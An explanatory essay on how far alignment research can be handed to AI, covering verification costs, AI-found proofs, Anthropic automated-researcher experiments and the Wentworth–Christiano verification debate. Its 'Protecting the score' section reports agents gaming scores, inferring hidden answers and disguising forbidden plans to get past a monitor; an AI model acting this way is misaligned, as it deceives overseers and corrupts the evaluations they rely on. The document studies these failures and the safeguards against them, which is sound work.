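Alignment researchers often use a different distinction, between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which Jan Leike of Anthropic introduced in 2024. Bowkis and colleagues describe it as a spectrum. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a paper's findings imply, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike suggests that fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste could hold back automated alignment research.

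A task's fuzziness is separate from its verification cost. The question "Does this training method still work on a model a hundred times larger?" can have a clear answer that costs millions of dollars to obtain. Bowkis and colleagues give the opposite example of deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The task is fuzzy because nobody can write down exact rules for what a bus looks like, but almost anyone can check the answer at a glance.

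The term "hard-to-supervise" applies only to fuzzy tasks whose results people systematically misjudge. In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists widely accepted, on little evidence, that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave the idea up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

A simple calculation shows why hard-to-supervise tasks deserve a separate category. Suppose eleven experts independently judge whether a piece of research is sound, and each is right with probability 0.6. The majority will be right about 75% of the time, and paying for more experts makes the verdict more reliable. If a shared misconception lowers each expert's chance to 0.4, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time. Adding experts then makes the verdict less reliable, and people may not suspect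 a problem because the experts still agree with each other more often than not. No amount of ordinary review can give the required confidence in a task like this. People need a different method, such as an experiment that could prove the experts wrong.

### The price of delegating

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply a version of this argument to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. They expect computing power to keep making automation cheaper, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. Tasks that are cheap to automate are safe to industrialise if verification is also affordable. When verification is too expensive, these tasks fall into what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where competition tempts companies to use work that nobody has checked.

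Murray explains in *Seeing real value from AI* that the supply of checkers may also shrink, because people learn to check work by doing junior jobs that AI is taking over. The prediction of a widening gap assumes that humans will keep doing the verification, but test suites and proof checkers already do it for some tasks. AI could check AI's work on other tasks, though Catalini and colleagues warn that models with the same blind spots will miss the same errors.

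The same comparison works for a single research task. Suppose a person gives the task to an AI, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the check finds a problem. The expected cost is

$$C = a + v + (1-p)\,d\,h + (1-p)(1-d)\,L.$$

Here $a$ is the cost of running the AI and $v$ the cost of the check. The AI's output is good with probability $p$, and the check catches a bad output with probability $d$. Doing the task by hand costs $h$, and a missed error causes a loss of $L$. Delegating saves money if $C$ is less than $h$.

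The figures in these two examples are invented. In task A, the AI has to devise a new algorithm that makes a large experiment feasible. This takes taste, but a person can check the result in 20 minutes by running the algorithm on test cases. In task B, the AI reads several hundred conversations with a model and reports how often the model deceived the user. The instructions are clear and the work is routine, but a checker has to reread most of the conversations. The result will also influence whether the model is released.

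| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---:|---:|
| By hand, $h$ | $6,000 | $1,500 |
| AI run, $a$ | $200 | $50 |
| Check, $v$ | $50 | $1,200 |
| Chance of a good output, $p$ | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Chance of catching a bad one, $d$ | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Loss from a missed error, $L$ | $20,000 | $50,000 |

For task A, the expected cost is $250 for the run and the check, $4,158 for doing the work by hand when the check finds a problem, and $140 for missed errors. The total is $4,548, which is less than the $6,000 cost of doing the whole task by hand, even though the AI fails 70% of the time.

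Retrying makes it much cheaper. Let $r = (1-p)d$ be the chance that an attempt is bad and the check catches it, which is 0.693 here. If the person allows up to $n$ attempts before doing the task by hand, the expected cost is

$$C_n = \bigl[a + v + (1-p)(1-d)L\bigr]\frac{1-r^n}{1-r} + r^n h.$$

With ten attempts, the cost falls to about $1,390, but the chance of ending up with a bad result rises from 0.7% to 2.2%, because each extra attempt could produce a bad output that gets past the check. Retrying can make up for an unreliable AI only if the check is very good. If the check caught only 90% of bad outputs, ten attempts would cost about $4,480, and about 19% of the final results would be bad.

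For task B, the run and the check cost $1,250, work by hand adds $90, and missed errors add $2,000. The total is $3,340, more than twice the cost of doing the task by hand, even though the AI gets it right 90% of the time. Skipping the check would raise the total to $5,050. Even a check that caught every error would lower it only to $1,400.

If the AI were right 99% of the time, the check would no longer be worthwhile, because task B would cost $1,459 with it and only $550 without it. With these figures, checking stops being worthwhile when the AI's error rate falls below about 4.1%, but people would need some reason to believe the rate is that low. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule that after $k$ clean results in a row, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/k$. Because this check catches only 60% of errors, it would take about 120 clean checks, costing roughly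 $145,000, to show that the error rate is below 4.1%. That expense could be worthwhile for a company with thousands of similar reports to write, but not for a researcher with ten.

The formula assumes that the check never rejects good work and that each new attempt is independent of the last, although an AI may repeat the same mistake. It has no separate term for delay or for danger in the check itself. It also assumes that people make no errors, which matters a lot for task B. If a person doing task B by hand made an undetected error 4% of the time, the work would cost $3,500, including the cost of those errors. Delegating would cost $3,460, allowing for human errors in the cases that people redo, so the two options would be almost equal.

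Patwardhan and colleagues applied a similar formula to real tasks, without the term for missed errors. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, produced its work about 90 times as fast as the experts. Including the time for an expert to review each output and redo those that were worse than a human's, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI, or 1.39 times with repeated attempts. Newer models fail less often, but Lijo points out that review time limits the speedup. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing work that takes 404 minutes to do, even an instant and perfect model could make the process only 3.7 times as fast.

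Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Other experts re-examined the outputs on which GPT-5 had lost to a human and rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In safety research, this cost could easily outweigh the rest of the calculation. If a missed error in task B cost $50 million instead of $50,000, for example because it led a company to release a dangerous model, the expected cost of delegating the task would be about $2 million.

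## The argument that cheap checks can replace taste

In task A, a cheap check made up for a poor success rate, because a person could simply let the AI try again. The case for sorting research by verification cost extends this from unreliable work to unreliable judgment:

1. Research taste is valuable because trying an idea is expensive, so it pays to choose well beforehand.
2. When experiments and checks are cheap, people can afford to try a great many ideas.
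3. Enough tries will turn up an idea as good as the one a person with taste would have picked.
4. So a task's need for taste does not, by itself, stop AI from doing it.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues make a similar point about an experiment at Anthropic in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). They write that if taste means only picking directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity. On their problem, simply training a model on its own predictions could work better than modeling the probability that each training label is correct, even though the second method might sound elegant.

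### What each step needs

Suppose an idea costs $c$ to devise, run and check, and works with probability $p$. If the tries are independent, it takes $c/p$ on average to get one that works. Taste raises $p$. If a researcher's ideas work one time in five and carelessly chosen ideas work one time in a hundred, the researcher needs 5 tries on average instead of 100. Saving those 95 tries is worth $1,900 at $20 a try, and $11.4 million at $120,000 a try, which is what each project in the TASTE benchmark would cost in computing alone.

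The cost $c$ includes the experiment as well as the check. A test that takes one second is little help if the model it tests takes a month to train. Elapsed time matters too, since a hundred week-long experiments run one after another take about two years. Running them all at once is faster, but then the results of one can't be used to design the next.

Searching also requires a more accurate check than choosing well does. If a check passes every good idea and wrongly passes a bad one with probability $f$, the share of passing ideas that are really good is

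$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose $f$, the share of bad ideas that pass the check, is 1%. If 30% of a researcher's ideas work, about 98% of those that pass will be good. If only one idea in a thousand works, that figure falls to about 9%. Someone who gives up taste therefore needs a check with far fewer false passes, which may cost more.

Finally, the search has to be able to reach a good idea. If one proposal in a thousand works, 3,000 independent tries have a 95% chance of at least one success. But if the AI keeps proposing versions of the same bad idea, more tries won't help. Partial credit helps here, as it does in training, because an agent can build on a method that partly works.

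### A proof that nobody had understood

Mathematics meets most of these conditions. Attempting a proof takes only computing time, and a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean, where each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematicians also rely heavily on taste, which Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes as an intuition for which techniques might work on an open question.

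Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns systems of equations of the form $x_i - x_j = b_{ij}$ in arithmetic modulo $k$, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. According to the conjecture, for large enough $k$, finding values that satisfy even 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. A fast method for finding such values would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and few experts believe such a method exists. The conjecture would also imply that doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is NP-hard for many optimisation problems.

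OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games conjecture on 6 October 2026. Experts had not neglected the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of the proof reached Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a leading expert on the conjecture, in September, and that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

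Proofs in this area often use a code, a very redundant way of writing a possible solution so that reading a few places is enough to test it. Choosing the code takes taste. Earlier attempts used two well-known ones, the long code and the Hadamard code, and got stuck. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She called the AI's choice a "completely new bizarre code" in messages to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, as he reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She still thinks there may be a proof with a more natural code.

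The proof came from a very broad search. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to one unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and that the average result took about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro's standard. If the model spent as long on each failure, it used roughly 32 hours for every group of results. A mathematician who spent years on each of 4,000 problems and failed at nine-tenths of them would spend many lifetimes on the failures.

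People could accept the proof long before they understood it. It came with a version in Lean, yet Aaronson wrote the next day that humans apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. Moshkovitz then spent weeks studying this proof with Khot, Minzer, Johan Håstad and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Her three-hour public lecture on it in November did not reach the soundness analysis, which is roughly the part that shows bad solutions cannot pass the test (Aaronson 2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*). The same thing happened with the Riemann hypothesis later that month. Readers soon confirmed that Levent Alpöge's proof, found with Claude, passed the checker, but even a shortened version had 300,000 lines, and leading mathematicians are only beginning to understand it.

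Lean certifies only the statement and proof written in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found in October that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result differed from the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem. Someone relying on a proof like this therefore has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but doesn't have to follow the paper.

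Checking is much harder without Lean. OpenAI says its model has proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem in 1,147 pages, but the company has not released the proof because a committee of five physicists first wants to be convinced it is correct. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that OpenAI warned of possible problems in the October results that had no Lean version. Thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that three manuscripts have since been withdrawn, all from a group without Lean proofs.

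Taste can also steer people away from an answer. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The solution used algebraic number theory, which the mathematicians involved had considered far-fetched for a problem in plane geometry. Thomas Bloom, one of nine mathematicians who verified and commented on the proof, wrote that to find it, a person would have had to spend a long time on the problem, bet against Erdős's opinion, want to translate the original construction into number theory, and know a fairly specialised part of that field (The Decoder, *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*). Few people would risk years of their career on that bet, but a failed AI attempt uses only some computing time.

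These proofs are strong evidence that a task can demand great invention and still be within AI's reach. They are weaker evidence that search replaced taste, because the model was not trying ideas at random. Training on problems with checkable answers may have given it an intuition for which techniques will work. If so, easy checks would still matter, but mainly during training, before the model saw the Unique Games Conjecture. The model's taste also might not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers.

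### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Two Anthropic experiments applied the idea to alignment research, where a test is never as reliable as a proof checker. In the first, Wen and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, using human judgments that are sometimes wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model label the training data for a stronger one. The aim is to make the strong model perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

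The measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR. If $A_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, $A_{\text{true}}$ the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and $A_{\text{method}}$ its accuracy after training by the new method, then

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{A_{\text{method}}-A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{true}}-A_{\text{weak}}}.$$

A score of 0 means no improvement on the weak teacher, and 1 means the wrong labels did no lasting harm. Wen and colleagues call a task like this outcome-gradable because a fixed test scores the result without needing anyone's opinion.

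The researchers used a weak model with half a billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion, so a training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong one could reach 80%, the researchers' result would mean 64.6% accuracy and the agents' 79.4%.

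If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the time the agents spent. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The comparison shows that $18,000 of searching can make far more progress on this problem than the researchers made in a week of careful work, but given these differences, it doesn't show that an agent has better ideas than a researcher.

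Some of the agents' successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. One method scored each training example partly by whether examples with similar internal representations in the strong model had the same label. It trained only on the highest-scoring half and reached 0.75. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", although they could follow it. Understanding the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with them would have, but they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

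The search still involved some judgment. Wen and colleagues considered a simpler program that chooses which ideas to keep and vary using only their scores. They argue that an agent has an advantage because it can read the training records, notice that a promising idea failed only because of a bad setting, and try again. They also found during development that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When free to choose their own steps, the agents would first run a small experiment to test the assumption behind an idea, which a researcher would call tactical taste.

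The agents could test so many ideas because the models were small, but the ideas didn't always work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues took two of the methods to new datasets in mathematics and programming. One worked on both, but the other failed on programming, where the strong model's own first guesses were too poor for the method to use. They then tried a method in Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4. It had reached 0.78 on the small models, but here it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they didn't get a good enough signal from the larger model, since they tried only one way of asking for its preferences. So far, the experiment has shown that agents can find excellent methods for small models, but not that those methods help with the models people use.

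### Thirty human ideas

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), gave a newer set of agents more varied work and compared them more fully with humans. The agents tried to train ten faults out of small models, including sycophancy, deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, revealing private information and helping with disguised harmful requests.

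Each fault had three to five tests, and a method's overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on each test. For $k$ tests with shares $s_1,\dots,s_k$, this is $(s_1 s_2\cdots s_k)^{1/k}$. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and 5% on a third would score 23%, whereas the ordinary average would be 35%. If a method made no improvement on one test, its overall score was zero, whatever its results on the others.

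The agents' scores rose on all ten faults. For each fault, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test no agent had seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They averaged 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety, had each published on at least one of the faults, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them on the same tests. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

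Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. That was a serious handicap, since an idea scored zero if it failed to improve even one test. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. An agent that scored zero could look at the result of each test and fix the weak part in its next attempt. The result is therefore better evidence about the value of feedback than about who has better ideas.

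The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck inflated it. Suppose all the methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 150 would then score about 5 points too high, and the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per fault, about 2 points too high. The test that no agent had seen is some evidence that the methods worked, but it compared them with the untrained model, not with the human ideas.

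Even so, the costs make search attractive. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour cost at most $960 in model fees, or about $6 for each of 150 methods. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, enough for almost 190 agent methods, excluding the cost of graphics processors. At those prices, an agent's ideas can be much worse on average than a researcher's and still be better value, provided the tests can pick out the good ones.

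For deception, the search found roughly what a person with taste had picked. The best human idea was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gave when asked plainly. The agents' best method used the same principle, and also trained on pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything. The agents' survey of earlier research already contained many of the ingredients, so they didn't have to discover the principle from scratch.

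In a further experiment on sycophancy, the agents made much less progress when restrictions ruled out the good solutions. Without restrictions, they closed 26.4% of the gap. Chen and colleagues then let them change the training data freely but train only by imitating example answers. The agents tried more methods than in any other version of the experiment but closed only 4.5%. Allowing a second training objective raised the figure to 18.7%. The experiment covers one fault in one model, but it suggests that choosing what to search over can matter far more than how long the search runs.

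Longer searches may also bring diminishing real improvement. For two faults, Chen and colleagues ran the conversational audit on methods from different points in the ranking. On deception, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method achieved almost all of the winner's improvement. Four methods per fault are too few to be sure, but agents may spend the second half of a search improving the score without making the model much safer.

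### When human direction helped

Human guidance seemed to help in April but not in August. In April, Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, loosely worded direction to explore and let another nine choose their own. The agents given directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The others soon settled on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own predictions.

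In August, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The scores were similar. They also gave teams of five agents five different human ideas for resisting disguised harmful requests. Over seven runs of each kind, these teams did no better than teams with one shared idea or none. The teams with no human idea scored highest, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

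Chen and colleagues measured the variety of proposals by their entropy, $H=-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i$, where $q_i$ is the share of recent proposals that belong to family $i$. An entropy of $H$ bits corresponds to $2^H$ families in equal use. Teams with five human ideas started at 1.9 bits, or nearly four families, and teams with one shared idea started at 1.5, or nearly three. This difference in variety disappeared after about 20 methods, and by the second half of the search all the teams were near 0.4 bits, little more than one family.

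Neither team tested why the two results differ, so any explanation is conjecture. The August experiment may not have kept the variety going long enough to help. Its agents were free to drop the human ideas and soon did, whereas the April directions kept the agents apart. The kind of guidance may also matter. A loose direction leaves agents room to respond to results. In April, Wen and colleagues found that agents did much worse when they started from a list of specific ideas Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but didn't work.

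The August agents may also have needed less help. They started from a survey of earlier research, and that research already includes methods that work reasonably well for faults like sycophancy. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in one run, the result fell from 29.4% of the gap to 20.7%. The April problem had no comparably good starting point, since most earlier methods recovered only about a fifth of the performance gap. The April result could also be partly luck, because it seems to come from one team of each kind.

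It therefore seems doubtful that diversity can replace taste as a general rule, although the April result supports the idea. In August, the agents' scores kept rising while variety stayed flat or fell slightly, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy relied on the same basic approach. Chen and colleagues also tried rejecting any proposal that another AI judged too obvious. The resulting methods did as well or better on the main tests, but in the conversational audit the new method was much safer for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. A better guess is that diversity helps when nobody knows where the good solutions are, and that once earlier researchers have found a promising area, agents do better to search it thoroughly. In that case, the agents get some of those researchers' taste from the survey.

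### Protecting the score

A search that tries hundreds of methods will find weaknesses in the test as well as good ideas. In April, the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained the same model repeatedly with different random settings and kept the version that happened to score best. Others worked out a few hidden answers by watching how the score changed, or used accidental patterns in the data. On the programming task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. That would normally be sensible, but it defeated the purpose of the experiment, which was to study learning from an unreliable teacher.

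None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and the agents found new ones after the researchers fixed the environment. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chat task for their main result, because it was harder to exploit. The 0.97 is still probably somewhat too high, because the agents could see their scores on that test throughout the search. The later success on new datasets is better evidence that the best method really worked.

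Chen and colleagues added more safeguards. The agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions, and the final test data was in a separate account that the agents had no permission to read. One monitor checked each program for forbidden data or help from a larger model. A second compared the program with the paper the agent had written before training, and rejected the program if the two differed in any important way. The agent could not change the paper afterwards to invent a reason for a result. A third monitor later read the full records, including the agents' reasoning.

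This last monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, 26 of which were only resubmissions of an unchanged model. In 10 cases, the agent had written training data that imitated the format of a test, and in 8 it had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues reported none of them as a final method. They say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low figure is weak evidence about agents that would.

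Using several tests at once was probably the most important protection. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection test, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two others, so the model got worse on one of them. They repeated this with disguised harmful requests, giving each of three teams a different test. All three teams improved on their own test, but on average their best methods did almost nothing for the tests the teams hadn't seen.

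Even the full set of checks missed some loss of ability. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their samples were so small that a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. The models' ability to follow detailed instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. A larger sample would have measured the loss more precisely, but checking each of the 1,601 methods would have cost more.

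### What people still supplied

The experiments support the argument, but only for choices made within a problem that already has a good test. Agents chose the method, designed the details and decided what to try next, which normally takes tactical taste, and they beat the people they were compared with. A later trial suggests this isn't limited to very small models. Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and in about 60 hours raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, so the 65% may overstate the improvement.

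People, not the agents, decided which problems mattered. Khot had turned a broad question about hard problems into a precise conjecture long before an AI proved it. Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision, picked two models with a large enough gap between them, and removed patterns in the data that would have given away the answers. Chen and colleagues chose the ten faults partly because public tests for them already existed. They read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each test before accepting it, and excluded tests that a model already passed too often or almost never passed. All of this takes judgment. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations.

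They also hope that agents can help remove that bottleneck. A general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train capable systems on problems where human judgments are unreliable, including research problems with no fixed test. Progress on outcome-gradable work could then make other work easier to hand to AI. But the solution would have to work on large models and on questions without known answers, and the one attempt to use an agent's method in production training made no measurable difference.

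Searching for a research agenda is much harder than searching for a training method. An agent could write a thousand agendas overnight, but no half-hour experiment can score them. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when an alignment failure is unknown or rare, and someone has to suspect that the failure exists before anyone can build a test for it.

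## Why checking can itself require judgment

Suspecting a failure and building a test for it both take judgment, and interpreting the result may take more. If people need the same skill to recognise good research as to do it, the tasks that demand the most taste will also be the hardest to check. Sorting tasks by verification cost would then be much the same as sorting them by judgment. Alignment researchers have long argued over the more general question of whether work is easier to verify than to generate.

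### Wentworth's counterexamples

Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, however long it took to solve. Computer scientists use the name NP for problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most of them believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people overgeneralize from this. NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easier than solving for other problems.

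His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints a single word and ends will do. But no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. Someone can run an unfamiliar program, but if it is still running after a year, they don't know whether it will ever stop.

Wentworth's more ordinary example is buying a fridge. He wants the one that is best by his own long-term values, but he can't write down a test for that, because his values differ from what he says he wants and from what he tends to choose. If an AI gave him a formal proof that one fridge was best, he couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right. One reader replied that this has little to do with computation, since choosing and checking are both easy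 if the buyer has a formula for scoring every fridge, and both hard if he doesn't.

Wentworth suspects that most things in his house have faults he never thought to check for. A chair and desk can seem fine but hold his neck at a bad angle, and when it hurts hours later, he has to work out why. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects alignment research delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way, because people won't know what to pay attention to.

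### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered that most people's intuitions about checking come from everyday life. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. He thinks these cases are relevant because they are ones where people want to delegate.

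He also thinks the halting example depends on borderline cases. Suppose he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make one by piling up twelve inches. If someone brings him a pile 6.0000001 inches tall, he would need very precise instruments to check it, but he can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

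The person setting the task can also ask for evidence that makes the result easier to check. One reader gave the example of a semiprime, which is the product of two prime numbers. Producing one takes a single multiplication, but confirming that a large number is a semiprime can mean factoring it, which is very hard. If the producer also has to supply the two primes, the check is quick.

Wentworth replied that sending work back is less promising when its producer is looking for something that will fool both the person and the test. He also considers everyday experience a biased sample, because people mostly outsource work they can check. He argued that reviewing a paper is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence.

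Christiano answered that if including an error meant a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He agreed that investigators miss a lot of fraud, but said delegation needs only a meaningful probability of catching it. He also accepted that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, since a flaw could be anywhere. But a claimed flaw is usually quite easy to check. An AI could therefore search for flaws, leaving people to judge only the ones it reports.

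In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years. Percy Heawood then found a map on which Kempe's argument failed. The flaw was hard to find but much easier to confirm once Heawood had pointed it out.

Christiano asked for examples of security flaws that remain hard to recognise even after someone points them out. He had looked at entries to a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they were explained. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. He pointed to juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though each lawyer explains what is wrong with the other's case. Another reader objected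 that juries may instead be unreliable because jurors misunderstand or ignore the legal criteria.

Christiano has the stronger argument here, because flaws vary in how hard they are to confirm. He pointed out that people can look for flaws that take one, ten, or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software they can settle a dispute about a flaw by carrying out the attack. If flaws that nobody can confirm were common, flaws that take a hundred hours to confirm should be common too, and people would notice some of those.

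### What they disagree about

Some of these claims are compatible because they concern different tasks. Nobody can check every possible program, as Wentworth says, but Christiano is right that someone who delegates doesn't have to accept every program. Christiano also says that verification is no easier than generation in plenty of cases. They disagree about how often people would fail to recognise a serious flaw that someone had pointed out, and about whether a meaningful chance of catching flaws is enough.

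Whether Christiano's standard is enough depends on how much damage one flaw can do. Suppose a reviewer catches each serious flaw with probability 0.2. If an agent's work over a year contains 20 of them, the reviewer will catch at least one with probability $1-0.8^{20}$, or about 99%, and can then stop relying on the agent. But the reviewer still has an 80% chance of missing any particular flaw, which matters if a single one could be fatal. Wentworth is thinking of cases like that. He later wrote that people can't delegate alignment work if their survival depends on even one property they can't verify. Christiano's standard is therefore reasonable for a routine experiment that people can repeat, but not for a final decision about whether to release a dangerous system.

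### Choosing what the test measures

Wei gives a website like Instagram as an example of something that takes years to build but that anyone can check quickly. A visitor can see whether photographs load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. Somebody has to realise that password storage matters before anyone will test it. Tools that prove a program correct don't remove this step because, as with Lean, people still have to get the formal statement right, which can take as much work as writing the program.

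In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike described a similar difficulty in experiments on overseeing AI that he and others did at OpenAI. They needed to sort outputs into good and bad but had no correct labels, so they measured progress with proxies. Leike said a common theme in their mistakes was that they should have measured something else.

Even a test that experts have screened can be poor. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI programmers, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects and marks each solution by running tests on it. People validated the problems by hand when they built the benchmark, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed" after a review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes one kind of fault. Programmers on open-source projects write tests to check their own particular change,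 so the tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. OpenAI adds that such faults have recently become easier to detect, so judging whether a test is valid may be getting easier.

### What a passed test means

METR has twice compared automated tests with human review of the same code. In one small study, described in its *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 problems from two large open-source projects. The projects' own programmers had solved these problems in 1.3 hours on average and written tests for their solutions, which the agent never saw. The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

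METR then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none was ready to use, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one didn't correctly do what the task required. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time needed to do the whole task. However, the two projects have unusually high standards, and METR's staff were judging on behalf of the people who run them.

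In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 problems. Maintainers decide what goes into a project, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change.

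The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human-written changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests (standard error 2.7 points). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

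Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the program or failed to fix the original problem, even though they had passed the tests. The tests rarely rejected acceptable changes. METR also showed the maintainers changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the maintainers found an acceptable change for only one of those problems, although METR hadn't picked these changes at random.

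Estimates of what a model can do depend heavily on how its work is checked. One common measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated this length at about 50 minutes using the tests and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are similar in length.

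The models might still be able to produce acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later models might get different results. METR found weak evidence that the models were improving more slowly when judged by maintainers than when judged by tests, but this difference largely disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

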